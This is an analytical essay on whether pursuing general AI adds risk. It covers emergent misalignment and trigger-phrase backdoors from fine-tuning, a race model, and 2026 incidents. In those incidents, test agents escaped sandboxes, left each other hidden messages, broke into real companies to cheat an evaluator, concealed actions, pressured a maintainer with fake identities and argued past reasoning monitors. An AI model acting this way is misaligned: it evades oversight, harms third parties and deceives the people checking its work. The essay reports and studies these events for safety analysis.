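
Ngo also considers manipulation. Persuasion suits narrow training because people supply plenty of feedback and human psychology changes too slowly for the data to go out of date. He distinguishes propaganda aimed at the public from "mind-hacking", the targeted use of more powerful techniques on people such as politicians. He expects AI-driven addiction to become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe, since most people can learn to avoid it, as they do with heroin. The allegations against Character.AI fit that description, because the alleged harms are terrible for the families involved but do not threaten civilisation.

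That leaves loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people can't readily stop them. Transformer says this risk does depend on AGI. That is a little too strong, because an agent could resist correction without matching people at most tasks. It would have to be fairly general, but it could still be bad at law or medicine.

Narrow software can also briefly act faster than its operators can respond. In May 2010 automated trading contributed to a crash that took roughly 1,000 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. But the trading programs could not oppose a halt, and a five-second pause in one key market helped prices to recover. A narrow system in charge of an electricity grid could do worse damage before anyone intervened. Ngo thinks ordinary engineering caution will deal with this danger. That seems optimistic after Tesla's experience with its own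 manual, but people could still end such a failure by switching the system off.

### Narrow products built on general models

All of this assumes we can tell which systems are narrow, which is getting harder. Harvey's legal software runs on models that can do much more than law. In biology, Zakaria thinks the boundaries are blurring between design tools, broader biology models and general AI, and warns that connecting a design tool to a general-purpose system could make misuse easier. General-purpose agents can already choose and run some biological tools by themselves, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). A safety review of only the tool or only the agent could miss what they can do together.

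Building on someone else's model is also common within biology. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models it examined were fine-tuned, meaning that developers had trained an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The most common starting point, ESM-2, deals only with proteins, so models built on it stay within biology. By contrast, when a firm fine-tunes a general language model, the training can change behaviour unrelated to the firm's product.

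Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about morality or the future of AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, and another model graded the answers.

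On eight questions that the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous suggestions to a user who was merely bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to how often an ordinary user might notice something wrong. In a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, rates reached 50% in some cases.

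In the comparison groups, models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had said it was for a computer security class. The flaws themselves were therefore not the cause. A plausible explanation is that the model learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

The researchers also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase appeared and almost none when it didn't, so a company that tested the model without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

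*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. Those subjects are much closer to what a narrow product might cover. The damage seems easy to undo once someone notices it. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

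These experiments used deliberately harmful data, and most firms have no reason to train a model on bad advice. Many don't fine-tune at all and only give the model instructions. A more likely accident is that a company trains a model on its own old records without realising how many errors they contain, but nobody has established how often that would produce the same effect. The effect does depend on the underlying model being general. If someone trained AlphaFold on faulty data, it would get worse at predicting proteins, but it wouldn't start advocating enslaving people.

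### Who is responsible when a deployer changes the model?

If a firm fine-tunes a general model to answer questions about medicines and the model starts to encourage self-harm, the firm should carry most of the responsibility, because it chose the data and decided to sell the result. It is also the only party certain to have the finished product before customers do. To catch the problem, it would need to test the model on subjects outside medicine, which a firm that sees itself as selling a medical product may not think to do.

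The original developer still bears some responsibility. If it does the fine-tuning on its own servers, as OpenAI does for its customers, it can screen the data and test the altered model. If it has published the model for anyone to download, it can only warn people in advance.

The law doesn't yet divide the duties this clearly. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on 6,000 examples would use a tiny fraction of that. The firm would still be responsible for its product under any rules that cover its sector, but it wouldn't have to assess the altered model as the original developer would.

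In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's US lawsuit allowed her to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over the design of its app, and to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The case settled before any court could decide whether a company that supplies the technology behind a chatbot has to pay for harm the chatbot causes.

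## Does the stated aim of general intelligence add danger of its own?

If two labs have equally capable models, the aim of general intelligence can add danger only through what a lab does with its models, such as how long it tests them or what it trains the next one to do.

The usual argument is that aiming for general intelligence starts a race. If whoever builds AGI first wins a decisive and lasting advantage, a lab that spends three more months on testing may lose that advantage to a rival that doesn't.

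### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

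A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε. Winning is worth s to it, so it gains sε. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 1/2.

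At that point neither team can do better by changing its own safety level alone (a Nash equilibrium), and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams had agreed on complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 1/4 to 1/2.

With n teams and no information, the equilibrium is s = µ/(en), capped at 1. The longer formulas for better-informed teams give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1.

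| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of capability (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

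More surprisingly, information about capability can make teams less careful. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is of the second team, so two evenly matched leaders take almost none. Today's labs publish benchmark scores with every release, which puts them closer to the right-hand column of the table than the left.

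Nobody has measured µ or e, so none of these percentages is a forecast.

### Which assumptions need the aim?

Much of the model would fit any market. A carmaker that tests its driving software for another year also risks losing customers, and more competitors can add to that pressure. But in most markets the second-best company still sells its products, and a company that causes an accident usually suffers more from it than its rivals do. The model assumes that only first place counts and that one team's disaster ruins everyone, which is close to what people who expect AGI to be decisive and dangerous believe.

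So far, the race to AGI has not given any lab a decisive advantage. The competition continued after Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and two weeks later the technology writer Dave Karpf thought Anthropic was winning. The better argument that AGI could give one lab a decisive advantage is recursive self-improvement, because a lab whose models speed up its own research might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival can close.

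OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company focuses its research on AI self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The company thinks it could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but gives that a lower priority. It already has what it calls an automated research intern, and wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

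Giving priority to automating its own research is the clearest sign that the aim of general intelligence changes a lab's behaviour. A company that only wanted to sell a general assistant could spend the same effort on making it better at bookkeeping. It might still automate its research, since AI researchers are expensive, but it would have less reason to put that ahead of features its customers had asked for.

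The aim probably also made today's capabilities arrive sooner. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 OpenAI set out to get much more computing power than it had planned, partly because it wanted to influence the effects of AGI. Nobody knows how much sooner the capabilities arrived as a result, and some of the technical foundations came from Google Brain, which did not have this aim.

Enmity is harder to attribute to the labs. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made the most extreme statement of it in September 2026, when he said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". That is close to e = 1, but it describes rivalry between governments.

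The aim could also make a lab more careful. Every team in the model counts a disaster as a total loss, which gives it a reason to slow down. A company that had no interest in AGI and regarded its models as ordinary software would worry less about disaster, so its reason to slow down would be weaker.

### What the labs' own people said in September 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the labs said they were in a race. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Pachocki, Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs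 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they believed that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

In an essay published on September 6, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI's main safety check is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. That check is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

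On the same day, OpenAI published figures on how much its research had sped up. Its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

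Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, publicly supported him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, and he didn't break it down into steps that others could check. It also covers AI from every source, so we can't use it to work out how much of the danger comes from anyone's aim. His remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because he is in a position to know and had no obvious reason to make his employer look worse.

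On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps. Labs would let outside evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

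Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised similar outside oversight. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Within one week, senior people at three competing labs supported going slower. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) explains that this may not be enough because each company can slow only itself. A company that paused might lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

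But the claim that nobody can slow down alone is too strong. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after the break-in to improve security. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in the model from Armstrong and colleagues, uninformed teams choose complete safety without any agreement when µ is at least as large as en. A lab can evidently pause for a short time, though it is much less certain that one could pause for a year.

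The insiders also disagree about what drives the race. Coxon blamed the pursuit of superintelligence, while Amodei blamed commercial incentives for the "race to the bottom". If Amodei is right, a company seeking only profit would face much the same pressure.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown across the industry could protect the leading company. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

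ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the warnings came shortly before the US midterm elections and let the companies present themselves as cautious leaders. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the reporter that talk of human extinction distracts from current harms such as the military use of AI.

There is also some evidence of a gap between what labs say and what they do. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, and Anthropic says it has asked for regulation for years.

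A company can profit from a true warning. Coxon gave up his job, which is hard to explain as marketing. The executives' sacrifices are better evidence of what they believe than their writing is. By that standard, OpenAI's slowdown counts in its favour and its lobbying counts against it.

### The case for a cautious lab at the frontier

Some people join AGI labs because the goal worries them. VandeHei and Allen report that every frontier lab now has a team trying to work out what its models are doing. A company that saw its product as office software would have had less reason to start such a team.

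Safety researchers may also need powerful models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Pachocki says safety techniques have tended to come out of general progress. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. But that technique also helped make chatbots good enough to sell, which brought more money into the race.

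*Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (April 2026) described Anthropic's strategy as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Amodei (2026) rejects part of that description in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them.

His example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. That is plausible, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies, so readers can't check how much changed.

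Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams behave alike, so their paper doesn't cover a lab that is more careful than its rivals. But their equations are easy to extend to a case where one lab keeps s = 1 whatever the others do, again with µ = 1, e = 1 and no information.

If the cautious lab replaces one of two racing teams, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, because its rival can win without giving up much safety and chooses a safety level of about 0.82. If it instead joins the two teams as a third competitor, the chance of disaster stays at almost exactly 50%, because it wins only about 4% of the time and the other two keep racing each other. An ordinary third competitor would have raised the chance to 67%.

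So a cautious lab does a lot of good if it replaces a reckless one, but very little if it only adds another competitor. No lab can prove which it has done. The calculation leaves out a lab's influence by example, which Amodei relies on, but it also assumes perfect caution, which no lab claims. A lab that wants to win more than 4% of the time has to be more capable than its rivals or accept more risk.

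Amodei concedes that there is a tension, because he thinks the race to the top works better for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) responds that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is still far from safe enough. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can influence others from second place. This last point is a good objection to any claim that Anthropic has to lead, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should be at the frontier at all.

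### Critics of AGI as a goal

Other researchers object to the goal for reasons that have little to do with a race. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) identifies six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" argues that talk of AGI aggravates several problems in setting research goals. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing. Another is "supercharging bad science". AGI is so vague a goal that no experiment can count against it, so researchers can present almost any good test score as progress towards it.

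Researchers also presume value-neutrality when they treat defining intelligence as a purely technical choice. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work, so it favours the abilities that employers pay for. A related trap is the "goal lottery", in which money or luck decides what a field pursues. Researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks to get attention, even when those benchmarks poorly predict how a model performs in use.

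"Generality debt" is the trap most relevant to safety. A developer that promises a system for everything can put off deciding what the system is for, and therefore what would count as a failure. In the remaining trap, "normalized exclusion", the people and disciplines left out of setting the goal come to seem irrelevant to it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are persuasive about research standards, but they acknowledge that most of the traps they describe also exist in fields where nobody mentions AGI. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field needs a single aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is hardly more precise than AGI.

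In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they connect to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that this pursuit concentrates power and harms marginalised groups, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps companies avoid accountability.

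The history may explain why some founders and funders found AGI attractive, but a goal's origins don't determine whether it is dangerous. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly specify or test a machine meant to do everything, and they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. This argument is stronger, but the testing problem it describes applies to any general system, including one from a company with no interest in AGI.

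### Meta before and after

Meta seems to offer a rare chance to study the stated aim separately from capability. It built large general-purpose models for years, then created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. In July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

Zuckerberg had already said in January 2024 that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence. In 2025 Meta made that aim more ambitious and gave it its own organisation, so comparing the company before and after can only show the effect of those changes, not the effect of adopting the aim.

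Meta's openness about its models changed the most. In July 2024 Meta let anyone download Llama 3.1, including its largest version, and Zuckerberg published an essay arguing for open models. His 2025 letter said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026 the new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, but did not let people download it.

Closing a model reduces some risks because Meta can still correct or withdraw it, but outside researchers can't examine it as closely. Meta's aim of building general intelligence is a doubtful explanation for the change, since DeepSeek wants AGI too and publishes its models. Other possible reasons are that Llama 4 had disappointed many users in April 2025 and that competitors could learn from anything Meta gave away. Zuckerberg had also said in 2024 that Meta might stop releasing models openly if their capabilities changed enough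 to make that irresponsible.

Meta's capital expenditure, most of it on data centres and their equipment, also grew, from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. But it had already forecast $64 billion to $72 billion for 2025 two months before it created the new lab, and Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet were also increasing their spending sharply.

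The change of aim fits better with what Meta paid for people. Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to lead the new lab. It also reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. But Meta had just released a disappointing model, and might have paid almost as much to catch up even if its aim had not changed.

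Meta's safety policy isn't closely tied to the aim of general intelligence either. Meta published its first safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, in February 2025, before the new lab existed. Publishing it fulfilled a promise Meta had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

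In 2026 Meta added loss of control to the risks it addresses. A California law that took effect that January requires large frontier developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control. The addition is what we would expect if Meta had started to take superintelligence seriously, but the law would have required Meta to address that risk whatever it hoped to build.

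## What can go wrong before anything is released?

Narrow products mostly do harm once people are using them. A customer was driving the Tesla that crashed in Key Largo, and Sewell Setzer was using an app Character.AI had already released. One exception came in 2018, when a test car Uber was using to develop its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. But that crash happened on a public street, where police and federal investigators could examine the scene.

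An AGI lab can have a serious accident with a model it hasn't released. Its strongest models spend weeks or months inside the company, first in training and testing and then in internal deployment, when staff use them for their work. Customers and most regulators can't see any of this. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who told reporters in September that these models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

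### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on an internal research model, which the company never planned to release, did most of the damage. They were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

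| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Began leaving messages for each other during training, then reached the internet | In late May an OpenAI team saw some of both |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to an internal software store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–8 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and testing resumed |
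| July 8–9 | Set up a new message board and broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company | No known alert |
| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and took credentials and some private data | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16 |
| July 13–19 | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on July 19 led staff to the agents, and the next day they made the connection to Hugging Face |

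Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into a user's account at another service, which OpenAI has not named. The article is also the source for the June alert.

The agents broke into these companies to get the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden string by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked how a model had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

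Some agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One reasoned that it shouldn't attack a real company and stopped, but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the training had rewarded it, so the tendency existed before the test began.

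Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that exposed the agents. In that time, one team saw the messages, on-call staff handled the June alert and a security team dealt with the crashed software store. But the leaders who ran the July response didn't know about the message board. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to the early signs, and says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run.

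OpenAI had also left these tests out of its chain-of-thought monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because it applies to the monitors OpenAI was running in August, which it had improved after studying the incident.

### What OpenAI paused

On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it acted both because of Hugging Face and because it had judged that Astra, then unreleased,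 presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its safety policy.

These restrictions slowed particular models more than they slowed the company. After OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra on August 7, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Gioino notes that in late September the company disclosed another escape and paused training again. In October, outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents, and the company has since extended that monitoring.

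The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the General Assembly, made the Hugging Face incident the subject of its first brief. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that together could put AI beyond human control: the system has the wrong goal, it can pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents it from doing so. He says all three occurred together in a real system.

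The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices, but it is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the brief also reports that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping these agents doesn't guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

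### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Its staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Within two days they found three incidents, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. In each, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in a contractor's test environment had left the connection open.

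Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to gain further access. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

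Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later took back much of that description. For its fuller assessment, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. It found nothing else as serious.

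Researchers also reran Mythos 5 from partway through its attack, adding stronger hints that the systems were real. It became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because that model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

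One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Any safety check that depends on what a model writes about itself has this serious weakness.

In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that Claude had coordinated with other agents, hidden its actions or pursued a goal beyond its task. In those respects, the incidents were milder than what happened at OpenAI.

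### The UK test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that same month. While comparing two simulated computer networks, it ran seven models through a hacking challenge a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

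In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

The institute's counts imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think it had to go out of bounds to solve the challenge, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

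The OpenAI agents had escaped, but UK AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, and it had no system to monitor the test as it ran. The activity began on July 25. The institute's security team noticed it on July 28 and contained it within about an hour.

The agent that attacked the software project edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its code, and it considered continuing under a new identity. UK AISI reported that it was not yet certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The analysis was still under way, and its results so far were mixed.

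### Safeguards that were off on purpose

All three organisations had deliberately left off some of the protections that customers get. OpenAI found that its research model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. On this evidence, we can infer little from the incidents about what an ordinary subscriber's assistant is likely to do.

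In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) go further, objecting that the UN panel draws attention away from ordinary corporate liability by treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. OpenAI's handling of the warnings in May and June supports their objection. A chemical company whose staff noticed a leak and carried on working could not expect to avoid liability by blaming the chemical.

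But better management would not fix the models themselves. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence pointed to real victims, which matters to any company that hopes to rely on its models when other defences fail. Labs also have a good reason to switch safeguards off during tests, because they need to learn what a model could do for someone who got around those safeguards. So they will regularly run powerful models with less protection than the public version has, and the test environment has to provide the protection that is missing.

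Another objection is that incidents are found where people look for them. Anthropic found its three because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search, and it missed the fourth because its first search was too narrow. A developer that has reported nothing may have had no incidents or may never have checked. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but nobody has comparable figures for the rest of the industry.

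Outsiders are poorly placed to fill that gap. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated the OpenAI models' behaviour, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review was to be brief and cover specific questions, not every cause. Anthropic has since given METR an initial eight weeks and wide access to its records.

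Accidents of this kind are not peculiar to AGI labs. UK AISI has no plan to build AGI, but it had a similar accident when it gave a capable model a hard task and an open connection. A firm that makes legal software could have one too if it tested an agent in the same way. The danger comes from what the model can do and how people run it. AGI labs are more exposed because they have the strongest models first and because they also train them, and it was during training that the OpenAI agents began to communicate.

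### Models that help to build their successors

Unlike most narrow developers, labs that aim at general intelligence can also use their unreleased models to build the next model, which is the first step towards recursive self-improvement.

How much AI agents speed up a project depends on how much of the work they can't yet do. Suppose writing code and running experiments take up 80% of a project's time, and AI agents make that part ten times faster. The project now takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its original time, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even instant coding and experiments would make it only five times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 20%.

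The feedback becomes powerful if each new model also takes over some of that remainder. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The next two would take 9 and 6.75 months, and in theory an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years. But if each advance also takes a third more work than the last, the two effects cancel out (0.75 × 4/3 = 1) and every generation takes 12 months.

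By "automated research intern", OpenAI means AI that does clearly specified research jobs while people direct it. Some of these jobs would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at the prices outside customers pay. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 worth.

People still did nearly all the high-level planning. They also had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures might suggest, partly because experiments need computing power no matter how fast someone writes the code.

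OpenAI's figures mostly measure the work put into research, and the company says measures closer to research progress are harder to develop. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power also grew a lot in that time. Agents generally succeeded at more of their tasks in July than in January, as judged by another AI system.

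Less formal signs also suggest that agents have removed some delays. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

Faster work on each task needn't mean faster progress overall. If research is getting harder, a great deal of help from AI may only be keeping progress steady, as in the example where every generation takes 12 months. If research isn't getting harder, the same amount of help could be shortening each generation. OpenAI gives no estimate of how fast it would have moved without AI.

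Even at a steady pace, an agent that helps to write training code or tests can introduce a mistake, or a bias in how it handles evidence, that affects the next model before anyone has noticed it in the current one. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs publish how long they spend building a system and how long they spend checking it. If building time fell while checking time stayed the same, outsiders would at least know that staff were hurrying to check a growing amount of work, or not checking some of it.

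### Should the strongest models stay inside?

After the public warnings in September, the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI shifted to models they had already built. According to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

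The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees hold each view. But there is public evidence that the unreleased models are far ahead. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

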